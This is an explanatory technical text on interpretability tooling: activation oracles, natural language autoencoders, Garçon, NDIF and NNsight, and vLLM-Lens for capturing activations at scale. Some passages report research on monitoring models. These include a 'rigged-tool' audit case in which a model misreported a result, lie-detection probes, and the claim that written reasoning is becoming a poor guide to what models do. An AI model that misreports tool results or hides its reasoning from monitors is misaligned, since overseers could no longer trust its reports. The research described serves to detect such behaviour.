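That graph was a check on another method, which translates activations into sentences. A researcher writes a prompt containing a special marker token, then replaces the marker's embedding with an activation from the model under study. In the rest of the prompt, the researcher asks in ordinary text what the activation contains. The model then runs as usual and writes an answer.

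Language models are bad at interpreting a middle-layer activation inserted in place of a word unless they are trained to do it, because their ordinary training does not include such inputs. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about these activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Anthropic published work on activation oracles in December 2025. Researchers train an oracle on activations for which they already know the answers, often because an earlier instruction in the prompt determined them, and the oracle has to generalise to other activations.

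Oracles can make things up, and they can draw on the wording of the question to do so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several and found that rewording a question moved scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle, asked about an activation from a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident explanation involving memorable brand names. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, a "yes" may come from the activation or just from the question.

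Natural language autoencoders remove the question. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes four or five short passages about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that allows a close reconstruction, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions at that stage. The measure is the fraction of variance explained:

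$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the real activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, which is high for a vector reconstructed from a few hundred words, but the reconstructions still miss 20 to 40 per cent of the variance.

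The method is most useful when a researcher doesn't know what to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations kept mentioning the response's language long before the model wrote any of it, as though the model were treating the user as a foreign speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

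Editing an explanation can also change what the model writes. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, used the reconstructor to turn both texts into vectors, and steered the model with the difference between them. This worked only about half the time, with the model ending the couplet in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on this model. The explanation reflected the model's planned rhyme, but imperfectly.

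### How far to trust the sentences

Natural language autoencoders produce the most readable output of any method here, which makes their errors easy to believe. In the couplet example, the explanation included "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations made false claims about the prompt at a substantial rate, and that further training did not reduce it. Claims about themes were more often right than claims about details. For a text on Korean history, an explanation might identify the dynasty correctly but name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

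Researchers can catch such mistakes by rereading the prompt, but they have no equivalent check for claims about what the model was planning or suspected. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading for themes and confirming anything important by other means. In the rigged-tool case, the explanations contained references to deception at the token where the model misreported the result, which would be alarming on its own. No such references appeared earlier, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive. The attribution graph supported what the explanations said about the precomputed answer, but it couldn't show what the references to deception meant.

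The verbaliser's training adds to the doubt. Before the reconstruction stage, the researchers taught it its style using summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This may be partly why its output reads like overheard thoughts, and the paper acknowledges that the step introduces unknown biases. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain, or draw on knowledge in its own weights. A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder is much less able to do this.

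The method also takes a lot of compute. Reconstruction training for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Each token's explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens, and the researchers consider much longer transcripts impractical. A notebook user therefore has to choose a few tokens to read. Each autoencoder also works on only the layer it was trained for. In one experiment, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint often mentioned the idea behind a set of odd behaviours, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the behaviours.

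Even so, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of a network's mechanisms, but now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

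Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. Anthropic says natural language autoencoders are still too expensive to use for this on a large scale while a model is training.

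## How can a notebook reach a model too large for one machine?

Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, takes up 810 GB at two bytes per weight. The GPUs in well-equipped research groups hold about 80 GB each, so the weights alone require eleven, and a typical server has eight. A researcher therefore can't load the model into the notebook's kernel. It has to run on a cluster, and the notebook has to send the experiment there and fetch the results.

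### Which models do researchers study?

If large models are hard to run, published research should favour small ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues checked this against the 411 works cited in the primer by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues. They excluded surveys, papers without model experiments, papers from before 2019, and papers that studied only closed models, custom models or networks other than transformers. For each of the remaining 184, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which random guessing gets 25 per cent.

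Much better open models were available from early 2023, yet in 60.6 per cent of the papers published since February of that year, the largest model studied scored below 40 per cent. The models studied were also smaller than the open models being released. The median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large in 2024. In the years between, the ratio varied between 4.8 and 67.7.

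The citations of one primer aren't a random sample of research, and researchers introducing a new method have good reason to use a small model. Some older models had no published MMLU score, so the researchers estimated one from models of similar size. The sample also stops in 2024. The paper suggests that engineering and infrastructure explain part of the gap, which is plausible, but a count of models doesn't show whether people couldn't run a large model or didn't need one.

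### One layer on several GPUs

A cluster usually runs a very large model with tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several GPUs that work on the same tokens together. This complicates even a simple hook. Suppose an MLP has four neurons with activations (2, 7, 1, 5), and one GPU computes the first two and another the last two. A researcher writes a hook that sets the most active neuron to zero. If each GPU runs the hook separately, the result is (2, 0, 1, 0) instead of the intended (2, 0, 1, 5), because each GPU zeroes the largest value in its own half.

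The server can avoid this by collecting the pieces into a full array, running the researcher's code on it, and splitting the result again before the model continues. The code is then the same as for a model on one GPU. This adds traffic between GPUs at every point in the model that the researcher reads or changes.

### Garçon puts the model behind a server

Elhage and colleagues describe how Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool introduced earlier, separates the notebook from the model. A researcher first launches a server, giving it a name and the location of a saved model. Garçon works out the model's configuration and the number of GPUs, and starts one process on each GPU. The researcher then connects from a notebook:

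```python
rmodel = garcon.connect("my-garcon")

def save_last(save_ctx, tensor):
    save_ctx.last = tensor[:, -1]

point = rmodel.probe_points["layers.4.mlp.post_activation"]
rmodel.forward(tokens, probes=[point.probe(save_last)])
readings = rmodel.recordings()
```

Garçon calls hook points "probe points" and hooks "probes", which are unrelated to the classifiers that other researchers call probes. The function `save_last` receives the neurons' activations and saves only the last token's activations in `save_ctx`, an object that stays on the server.

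The call to `forward` sends the tokens and the function to the cluster. The notebook converts the function into bytes with cloudpickle, a Python library. A server process called rank 0 receives the request and passes it to the others. The processes run it in lockstep, each doing its share of every step and exchanging data with the rest where the model requires it. The server gathers any saved values from other GPUs at rank 0, and the last line of the example brings the saved values to the notebook. As in PyTorch, a hook can also return a changed array, and researchers can run backward passes to get gradients.

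The ablation example in Garçon's description contains a mistake that shows one hazard of sending functions from a notebook to a server. The function takes the neuron's number as `mlp_idx`, but the line that sets the neuron to zero refers to `unit`. In a fresh notebook, the code fails on the server because `unit` isn't defined. But if an earlier cell had used `unit` for something else, cloudpickle would pack that value with the function, and the server would ablate the wrong neuron without raising an error.

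### Why not just save everything?

With Garçon, the researcher must define a hook, run the model, and then request the recordings. Elhage and colleagues admit that this is somewhat unwieldy. A cache like TransformerLens's is more pleasant to use, but they rejected that approach for three reasons.

One problem was the amount of data. In the 80-layer model used as an example earlier, a single prompt of 8,192 tokens produces 687 GB of attention patterns. Garçon therefore captures only what a researcher requests.

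Researchers also often want only a small part of an array, such as one token's values, or a summary, such as the length of each vector. A hook can compute this on the server. The same model's residual stream takes up 11 GB across all layers and tokens, but the last token's vectors take up only 1.3 MB.

The remaining reason was that some experiments need to keep data between runs. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers may run millions of passages through the model and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. A Garçon hook can keep a running list of the ten strongest examples for each neuron. For each new passage, the hook compares the neuron's activation with the weakest entry on its list and replaces that entry if the new value is higher.

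Even GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 neurons, would produce about 7.4 terabytes of activations on a million passages of 100 tokens, at two bytes per activation. The lists would take up a few megabytes. Elhage and colleagues estimate that returning the full activations to the notebook would make this kind of computation orders of magnitude slower.

Most experiments don't need all of this, so Anthropic also wrote a simpler interface, `easy_garcon`, for looking at the activations from one prompt.

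### Time to first plot

Garçon is also useful for small models, because it cuts the loading time that makes up much of the "time to first plot". A Garçon server can keep a commonly used model in GPU memory for as long as people need it, so a new notebook only has to connect. Servers launched from a notebook are named after the model's location. If the researcher reruns the launching cell, Garçon reconnects to the existing server. These servers shut down after an hour without activity, so researchers don't have to remember to free the GPUs.

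By December 2021, Anthropic's interpretability researchers used Garçon for essentially all their work, including on models small enough to run directly in a notebook. They liked having the same interface for every model. The tool was about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing software for running models across many machines, and the company did not release it.

### One copy of the model for many researchers

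NDIF, the project behind NNsight, offers similar access to people outside a large company. It keeps open models loaded on a cluster, and researchers send their experiments to the copy that is already running. NDIF uses the same NNsight code for this as for a local model, with an access key and one extra argument:

```python
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-70B")
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", remote=True):
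    last = model.output.logits[0, -1]
    difference = (last[paris] - last[rome]).save()
```

Here `paris` and `rome` are the two words' token numbers. In the first line, NNsight builds an outline of the model from its configuration file. The outline has the right names and shapes but no weights, which would be a 140 GB download. The code in the trace refers to this outline.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe what happened to such a request in the 2025 version of the service, when NNsight still recorded experiments as graphs:

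1. NNsight converted the graph to text and sent it to NDIF's web server, which placed it in a queue for the requested model.
2. The process in charge of the model's first piece, or shard, received the graph and sent a copy to every other shard.
3. The shards ran the model together. Where the experiment touched a split array, NDIF gathered the full array, ran the researcher's operations, and split it again.
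4. The first shard put the saved values in storage and notified the researcher's computer, which downloaded them.

Only values marked with `.save()` return to the notebook, so what you save matters far more than it does when you run a model locally. The example returns a single number. Saving all the logits for a batch of 32 prompts of 1,000 tokens would return about 8 GB, because Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

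NNsight can also combine several runs into a session and send it to the server as one request. A later run can then use a value from an earlier one without that value passing through the researcher's computer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give the example of training a linear probe on Llama 3.1 405B for 50 passes over a dataset. The activations stay on the cluster, and the server returns only the probe.

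### How fast are remote experiments?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running NNsight on a machine reserved for one researcher, using the same four-H100 setup and patching task as in their comparison of libraries. They tested several sizes of OPT, an older family of open models from Meta, and two Llama models. The table gives times in seconds. The last column, calculated from the others, shows roughly how many patches it takes for the reserved machine to make up for the time spent loading the model.

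| Model | Load on reserved machine | Set up on NDIF | One patch on reserved machine | One patch on NDIF | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 4 patches |
| OPT-13B | 5.97 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 16 patches |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 | 27 patches |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 8 patches |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 | 114 patches |

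The patch itself was slower on NDIF than locally at every model size tested, usually by 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, which the paper attributes to communication. NDIF's advantage comes entirely from skipping the loading step. Counting both loading and one patch, NDIF is already faster at 1.3 billion parameters, taking 1.04 seconds compared with 1.31 locally. These measurements don't support the threshold in the paper's conclusion, which is that remote execution improves runtime for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

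For a quick look at a 70-billion-parameter model, NDIF therefore saves most of a minute. A long experiment can be slower on NDIF than on a reserved machine. Testing all 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B at 15 token positions takes 1,200 patches, which would take about 41 minutes on the reserved machine and 47 minutes on NDIF as separate requests. Sending them as a session should remove part of the difference. The six extra minutes matter little to someone who doesn't have four H100s. The comparison also leaves out the wait for a reserved machine to become free, which can be much longer than the experiment at a busy computing centre.

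### Sending the experiment or sending the activations

Petals is another way to share the work of running a large model. Volunteers each load a few layers on their own GPUs, and a prompt passes from one computer to the next until it has gone through the whole model. To patch the residual stream, a researcher receives it at the chosen layer, edits it on their own computer, and sends it back into the network. The researcher's code never runs on anyone else's computer, which is good for security, but the activations have to cross the internet in both directions.

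| | Where the model runs | Where the researcher's code runs | What crosses the network for a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved machine | GPUs allocated to the researcher | The same GPUs | Nothing |
| Garçon | A server launched for one model | The server's GPUs | Hook functions out, saved values back |
| Petals | Volunteers' computers | The researcher's computer | Hidden states in both directions |
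| NDIF | A shared cluster | The shared cluster | The experiment out, saved values back |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared Petals and NDIF by setting up private copies of both services on a server with one A6000 GPU, connected to the client at about 60 MB per second. The two had similar speeds for ordinary inference when both returned the final hidden states. NDIF was much faster for activation patching because it computed the logit difference on the server and returned only that.

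The size of the arrays explains why. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the residual stream after one layer takes up 524 MB for 32 prompts of 1,000 tokens. At 60 MB per second, sending this data to the researcher would take almost nine seconds, and sending it back would take as long, while the 32 logit differences take up only about a hundred bytes. The test conditions also favored Petals, since a private server avoids the slow and unreliable connections of a real volunteer network.

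### Waiting in line

Sharing one model saves memory, but users may have to wait while it handles other people's requests. In another test, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated 1 to 100 people using Llama-3.1-8B on one 48 GB GPU. Each simulated user requested the output of one randomly chosen layer on a prompt of up to 24 tokens. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times also varied more.

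That is to be expected, because NDIF at the time queued requests and ran a separate forward pass for each one. If a request takes half a second, the hundredth person waits 50 seconds. Real experiments also vary in length far more than those in the test, and a session that trains a probe could hold up everyone behind it.

The developers planned to combine several people's prompts in one batch and give each person's code access only to that person's rows. NNsight already does this for a single user who puts several prompts in one trace. Combining requests would help most with short prompts, which leave much of a GPU's capacity idle. But an error in separating the rows could let one person's experiment affect another's results.

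### Whose code may run on the server?

Garçon runs any Python function a researcher sends it, and that function can do anything the server process can, such as read files or change the model's weights. Unpacking the cloudpickle object that contains the function is also a risk, because it can run code before anyone calls the function. This may be acceptable within one company, where the users are colleagues who can already download the weights, but the operators of a public service can't assume the same about their users.

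The two papers disagree slightly on whether users can share a model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, arbitrary code makes sharing unsafe, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy. Elhage and colleagues write that several users may share a server, since Garçon stores recordings separately for each connection. Users who trust each other can evidently share a server, but separate recordings don't prevent one user's hook from altering the model for everyone else.

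NDIF originally accepted only graphs. Each node named an operation, and the server checked that name against a list of permitted operations. If the list contains only operations on arrays, a graph can't open a file or contact another computer. The server also blocked direct access to the weights, so one person's experiment couldn't change the model for the next user.

Researchers can still imitate a change to the weights, because adding a matrix $\Delta$ to a weight matrix $W$ has the same effect as adding something to its output:

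$$(W + \Delta)x = Wx + \Delta x$$

The shared model computes $Wx$ as usual, and the experiment adds $\Delta x$ for that run only. One of the paper's examples trains a LoRA adapter, in which $\Delta$ is the product of two narrow matrices, on the last MLP of Llama-3.1-70B. The adapter adds its correction to the MLP's output in the same way, even though an MLP is not a single matrix. With an inner dimension of 4, the adapter has 65,536 weights. The server creates and trains them, and the researcher downloads the trained weights.

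The move to ordinary Python in NNsight 0.5 made experiments easier to write but harder for a server to check. A server can inspect a graph one operation at a time, but a Python program's operations may not be determined until it runs. As of January 2026, NDIF's technical guide to NNsight covered a whitelist of Python modules as part of remote execution. Such a list limits what code can import, so it can block the standard modules for handling files and network connections.

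This is weaker protection than a list of operations. In Python, code can often get from an ordinary object to its class, and from there to other parts of the running program, without importing anything. Public services that run strangers' code therefore usually confine it to a separate process or container with few permissions. Confinement is awkward for these tools because the code has to read and change arrays in GPU memory during a forward pass, and stricter separation from the model makes those arrays harder to pass back and forth.

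Attackers have little reason to steal the weights of an open model, since anyone can download them. The service mainly needs to protect the cluster and other users' prompts and results. With a closed model, it would also need to protect the weights. Users can also stop everyone's work by accident, with an endless loop or an experiment that fills the GPU's memory, so a shared server needs time and memory limits regardless of its security measures.

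### What NDIF offers

Northeastern University develops NDIF with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, whose Delta cluster is part of the project, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The US National Science Foundation reports in *NAIRR at 2 years* that the project also uses the newer DeltaAI cluster and resources from NAIRR, a national programme that gives researchers access to computing for AI.

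The service is free, but users need to register for a key. As of April 2026, NDIF's *Get Started* page listed Llama 3.1 models of various sizes and DeepSeek-R1 models, and a separate status page showed the current selection. Both families were more than a year old by then. Free access helps researchers move beyond GPT-2, but it doesn't give them the best open models.

It is also unclear who can use the service. NDIF describes all its models as open for public use, but *Remote Execution*, a guide for the independent probe-training library lmprobe, warns that NDIF limits access to users in the United States. NDIF's own statement deserves more weight, but researchers outside the United States should confirm they have access before planning a project around the service.

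A group that needs other models or more privacy can run its own service. NDIF publishes the server's code with instructions for starting it in Docker, software that packages a program with everything it needs to run.

### A European copy

A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany did this in 2025, with advice from the NDIF team. Their pilot, described in *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025), ran from 12 May to 25 June. They chose 16 researchers in seven European countries from 29 applicants and gave them free access to a server with eight 48 GB A6000 GPUs.

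| Model | Parameters | GPUs assigned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.6 billion | 5 |

The software couldn't put two models on the same GPU, so GPT-2 small, which needs about half a gigabyte, took up a whole 48 GB card. At two bytes per weight, the three models come to about 158 GB, or 41 per cent of the server's 384 GB. Activations used some of the rest, but much of it was probably idle. The group also had to work out by trial and error how many GPUs each model needed.

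Usage grew from a few requests in mid-May to more than 700 on one day in late June. The server handled most of them, but models sometimes froze, and some models spread over several GPUs crashed. Participants also complained that downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. Garçon's designers had tried to avoid this problem by reducing data on the server. NNsight lets users do the same, but they have to write that step themselves. Participants requested several features that would have made this easier, including compressed results, a logit lens on the server, and a way to select the largest activations and train a probe on them in one job. The lack of built-in support for training sparse autoencoders remotely also slowed some participants.

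Participants rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use. About half of those who answered estimated that it saved them 10 to 30 per cent of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50 per cent, and one person estimated more. Those shares would fit a total of just six respondents, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few people gave feedback. The estimates also came from volunteers who had applied because they needed computing power, so they are weak evidence about researchers in general.

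The group also tried to run the service on a supercomputer at Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen, which has AMD GPUs with 192 GB of memory each. Most of the PyTorch code worked with minor changes, but the computing centre's rules were a bigger obstacle. The centre doesn't allow Docker, for security reasons, and its jobs have fixed time limits, whereas a service like NDIF has to keep running and wait for requests. This experience suggests that Europe's large public supercomputers would need different policies to host such a service.

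After the pilot, the Ansbach server remained available to selected users. The group was negotiating for newer GPUs at Heilbronn University and planned quotas or reserved time slots to share them fairly. Participants had asked for more models, especially recent compact ones such as Qwen and Gemma 3, and for a quick way to switch between models during an experiment.

The pilot also suggests that a shared server alone won't close the gap that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured. Participants could use a 70-billion-parameter model for free, so lack of hardware can't explain why they mostly ran the 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-2, which runs on a laptop. They may have been testing their code on a small model first, as many people do. The pilot had only 16 participants, lasted six weeks and used a server that sometimes crashed on models spread over several GPUs, so it can't show what researchers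 would do with reliable access.

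## How can activations be captured at the speed of a modern inference server?

Garçon and NDIF let a notebook reach a model that doesn't fit on one machine, but they don't make the model run faster. Speed hardly matters for a single patch on a short prompt, but it matters a great deal for applying a probe to thousands of long conversations or collecting billions of activations to train a sparse autoencoder. Companies that serve chatbots get this speed from inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which run one model for many requests at once. Ordinary Transformers code is roughly ten times slower than vLLM, according to vLLM-Lens's developers, whose plug-in is described below.

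A common workaround was to generate text with vLLM, load the same model in Transformers, and run the finished text through it to collect activations. Schmitt-Ulms warns in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that small numerical differences between the two programs can cause bugs. Capturing activations inside the engine avoids the second run, but most of the techniques that make an engine fast also interfere with hooks.

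### What makes an engine fast

Text generation has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens together. During decode, it produces one token per forward pass. The engine stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, so each decode pass processes only the newest token. With a single request, decode wastes most of the GPU's capacity, because the GPU must read every weight from memory to produce one token. When fifty requests share a pass, the GPU does fifty times as much arithmetic but reads the weights only once.

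Inference engines use continuous batching. After every pass, the engine removes finished requests and adds waiting ones, so a short answer never waits for a long one to finish. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM joins all the requests' tokens into one long sequence, with masks that stop one request from attending to another. This avoids padding short prompts to the length of the longest, but it removes the batch dimension that most interpretability code relies on.

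A very long prompt could take up a whole pass and delay other requests, so the engine splits it into chunks and processes them over several passes. A hook then receives the activations for one prompt in pieces, mixed with activations from other requests.

Prefix caching can prevent hooks from capturing some activations. When two prompts start with the same text, vLLM reuses the keys and values from the first prompt instead of computing them again. It does this in blocks of 16 tokens, so if two requests share a 40-token system prompt, the engine skips the forward pass for the first 32 tokens of the second request, and a hook has nothing to capture there. If a steering vector was applied while the model processed the first prompt, the cached keys and values may also pass its effect on to an unsteered request. vLLM lets users limit reuse to requests with the same label, called a "salt", or turn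 prefix caching off.

Tensor parallelism, described in the previous section, leaves each GPU with only part of some activations.

The last obstacle is the CUDA graph, a recording of GPU operations that can be replayed without running the model's Python code. During decoding, each GPU operation is so short that the time Python takes to launch it becomes a large part of the total time. To avoid this delay, vLLM records the whole sequence of operations at startup for several batch sizes, then replays the recording with the same array shapes and memory addresses. A PyTorch hook may run during the recording, but it won't run during replays. Switching to eager mode, in which PyTorch launches each operation separately, makes hooks work again but loses the speedup.

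### Whose rows are these?

Suppose an engine is handling three requests. Request A has a six-token prompt and has just generated its first token. Request B is new and has a four-token prompt. Request C has an eleven-token prompt, and the engine processed the first eight tokens in the previous pass. The next pass has to process one token for A, four for B and three for C, so the residual stream is an array with eight rows:

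| Rows in the array | Request | Positions in that request, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 6 |
| 1 to 4 | B | 0 to 3 |
| 5 to 7 | C | 8 to 10 |

The engine already has to keep track of this for its own attention code. In vLLM, a list called `query_start_loc` holds the boundaries, here `[0, 1, 5, 8]`, and a second list holds the names of the requests. A tool can use the two lists to separate the rows:

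```python
starts = [0, 1, 5, 8]
for i, name in enumerate(["A", "B", "C"]):
    rows = stream[starts[i]:starts[i + 1]]
```

To steer only request B, the tool adds the vector to `stream[1:5]`. To find a token's position in its own request, it subtracts the request's starting row from the token's row and adds the number of tokens the engine has already processed for that request. For example, row 6 belongs to request C, and its token has position 6 − 5 + 8 = 9.

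The familiar index `[:, -1]` would give the wrong result here without raising an error, as it did after the Transformers update described earlier. It selects the last number in each row instead of the last token of each prompt. The last tokens are in rows 0, 4 and 7, each just before a boundary.

The layout also lasts for only one pass. In the next pass, all three requests are in decode and have one row each, unless A has finished and a new request has taken its place. A tool that worked out the rows once and reused them would soon steer the wrong request.

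### vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, developed vLLM-Lens to handle this bookkeeping. The plug-in supports probes, steering and activation oracles. A researcher asks for activations through vLLM's ordinary settings for a request:

```python
params = SamplingParams(
    max_tokens=1,
    extra_args={"output_residual_stream": [21]},
)
```

Cooney (2026), in *vLLM-lens*, describes the three points at which the plug-in enters vLLM's pipeline:

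1. It intercepts the call that starts generation and takes out the extra arguments. It installs PyTorch hooks if they aren't already there, and sends any steering vectors to vLLM's worker processes, usually one per GPU.
2. During the forward pass, the hooks read the boundaries and request names and apply each operation to the right rows. They move captured activations to ordinary CPU memory and compress them without loss.
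3. Before the response goes back to the user, the plug-in collects that request's activations and attaches them. It also trims the surplus, because vLLM often computes a few tokens beyond the end of an answer.

Because each request has its own settings, one batch can contain a steered conversation, a probed one and an ordinary one. This is useful in an audit, where a researcher may want to question a model while a probe reads its activations. vLLM-Lens also works with Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, so researchers can collect activations along with the model's answers during an evaluation.

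The plug-in captures the residual stream from only one of the GPUs that share a layer, because they all hold the same copy. For example, suppose two GPUs each hold half of an MLP's neurons, and the output for one token has two numbers. The first GPU's neurons contribute (1, 3) and the second's contribute (2, −1). The GPUs exchange and add their contributions in a step called an all-reduce. Both then have the full output, (3, 2), and add it to their own copies of the stream.

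Every GPU has to add the steering vector. If only the first did, the two copies of the activations would differ, and the next layer would combine results computed from different inputs. Reading from one GPU isn't enough for neurons or attention heads, because they are split between the GPUs.

### How much faster is it?

The vLLM-Lens developers timed several tools on the same task, which was to generate 1,000 completions with OPT-30B and save the residual stream at one layer for every token. The prompts came from Alpaca, a dataset of written instructions. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than plain Transformers, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of NNsight 0.6.3, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20 per cent slower than vLLM without saving activations.

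At those ratios, a job that takes 10 minutes with vLLM alone would take about 12 minutes with vLLM-Lens, an hour and a half with Transformers, two hours with NNsight and nine hours with TransformerLens. The spread is much larger than in the patching benchmark described earlier, where four libraries took nearly the same time on larger models. A patch needs one pass over a prompt, whereas this task involved generating text, where an engine's batching and caching help most.

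Oddly, NNsight on vLLM was slower than Transformers without vLLM. The developers attribute this mostly to problems that a pending change to NNsight addressed, and to the manual batching they had to add to keep those problems from filling the computer's memory. When they tried the new code, it matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. NNsight has since moved from version 0.6.3 to 0.8.4, and NDIF still includes a vLLM wrapper with it, so the 10.6 figure isn't useful for choosing between current versions.

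The developers also tuned vLLM-Lens on Isambard, the same cluster they used for the benchmark, which may have favoured it. They used the other tools' default settings, and started with a batch size of 512 and halved it until the run fitted in memory. They didn't test NNsight's remote execution. But they expect vLLM-Lens to have a bigger advantage in real audits, where different requests in one batch need different operations.

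Speed on a 30-billion-parameter model is only part of the case for the tool. The developers also ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-play examples with much larger models, using machines with four H100 GPUs each:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1 min 58 s |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3 min 22 s |
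| GLM-5 | 745 | 20 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4 min 26 s |

Kimi K2.5 wouldn't fit on sixteen H100s at two bytes per weight, so its weights must have been in a more compact format. For the three largest models, vLLM-Lens combined tensor parallelism with pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different machines. NNsight's vLLM version had no pipeline parallelism at the time, and it ran out of memory when the developers tried it on several machines. A five-minute run on a trillion-parameter model is short enough for a researcher with sixteen GPUs to change a probe and try again.

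### Three billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described how the company modified SGLang to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model. Goodfire needed activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder.

Goodfire's engineers avoided several problems by limiting what they captured. They prepared all the text in advance, so the engine only had to run prefill, not generate text. Recorded graphs mainly speed up decode, so the engineers could do without them. They also read the residual stream, as vLLM-Lens does, after their eight GPUs had combined their parts of the MLP's output, so they had no pieces to reassemble.

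The remaining problem was moving the data without making the model wait. If a hook copies an array directly to CPU memory and waits for the copy to finish, the GPU may have nothing to do in the meantime. Goodfire's version works in stages:

1. The forward pass copies the activations to a reserved area of GPU memory and continues. This is quick because the data never leaves the GPU. A short record of where the copy is and which tokens it contains goes into a queue.
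2. A separate thread takes the record from the queue, waits for a signal that the first copy is complete, and transfers the data to CPU memory that the GPU can write to directly.
3. Another thread splits the batch into its original documents, works out each token's position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, one machine would need

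$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000{,}000}{14{,}000} \approx 214{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 59.5 \text{ hours}$$

so ten machines take just under six hours, as Goodfire reports. The company estimates that a simpler approach on the same machines would have taken nearly a week, which works out at about 500 tokens per second each.

The compressed data took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token. Kimi K2's residual stream is 7,168 numbers wide, so at two bytes per number the uncompressed data would have taken up 43 TB. Each machine therefore produced about 200 MB of raw activations per second, a small fraction of what the connection between a GPU and its host computer can carry. The staging was meant to avoid pauses. If Goodfire had wanted all 61 layers, storage would have become the harder problem, because the data would have taken up about 2,000 TB at the same compression.

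Goodfire trained its autoencoder on this data and used the features to steer the model's written reasoning during generation. Steering required changing activations as well as reading them, and the engineers built it on the same modified server.

### A capture feature inside vLLM

From version 0.18.0, vLLM can save hidden states (its name for the residual stream) without a plug-in. The feature came out of work on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had code to deliver them.

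According to Schmitt-Ulms, the new feature reuses that code by installing a dummy draft model that proposes nothing useful and stores the hidden states in its own KV cache. vLLM's existing cache exporter then writes them to a file. The hidden states are stored in the same kind of memory pages as keys and values, so the feature works with chunked prompts and prefix caching, even when a simple hook would miss the cached tokens.

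It writes the activations to files because the arrays are too large to send back in an ordinary response. Activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B, whose residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, take up 268 MB for one 8,192-token prompt at two bytes per number.

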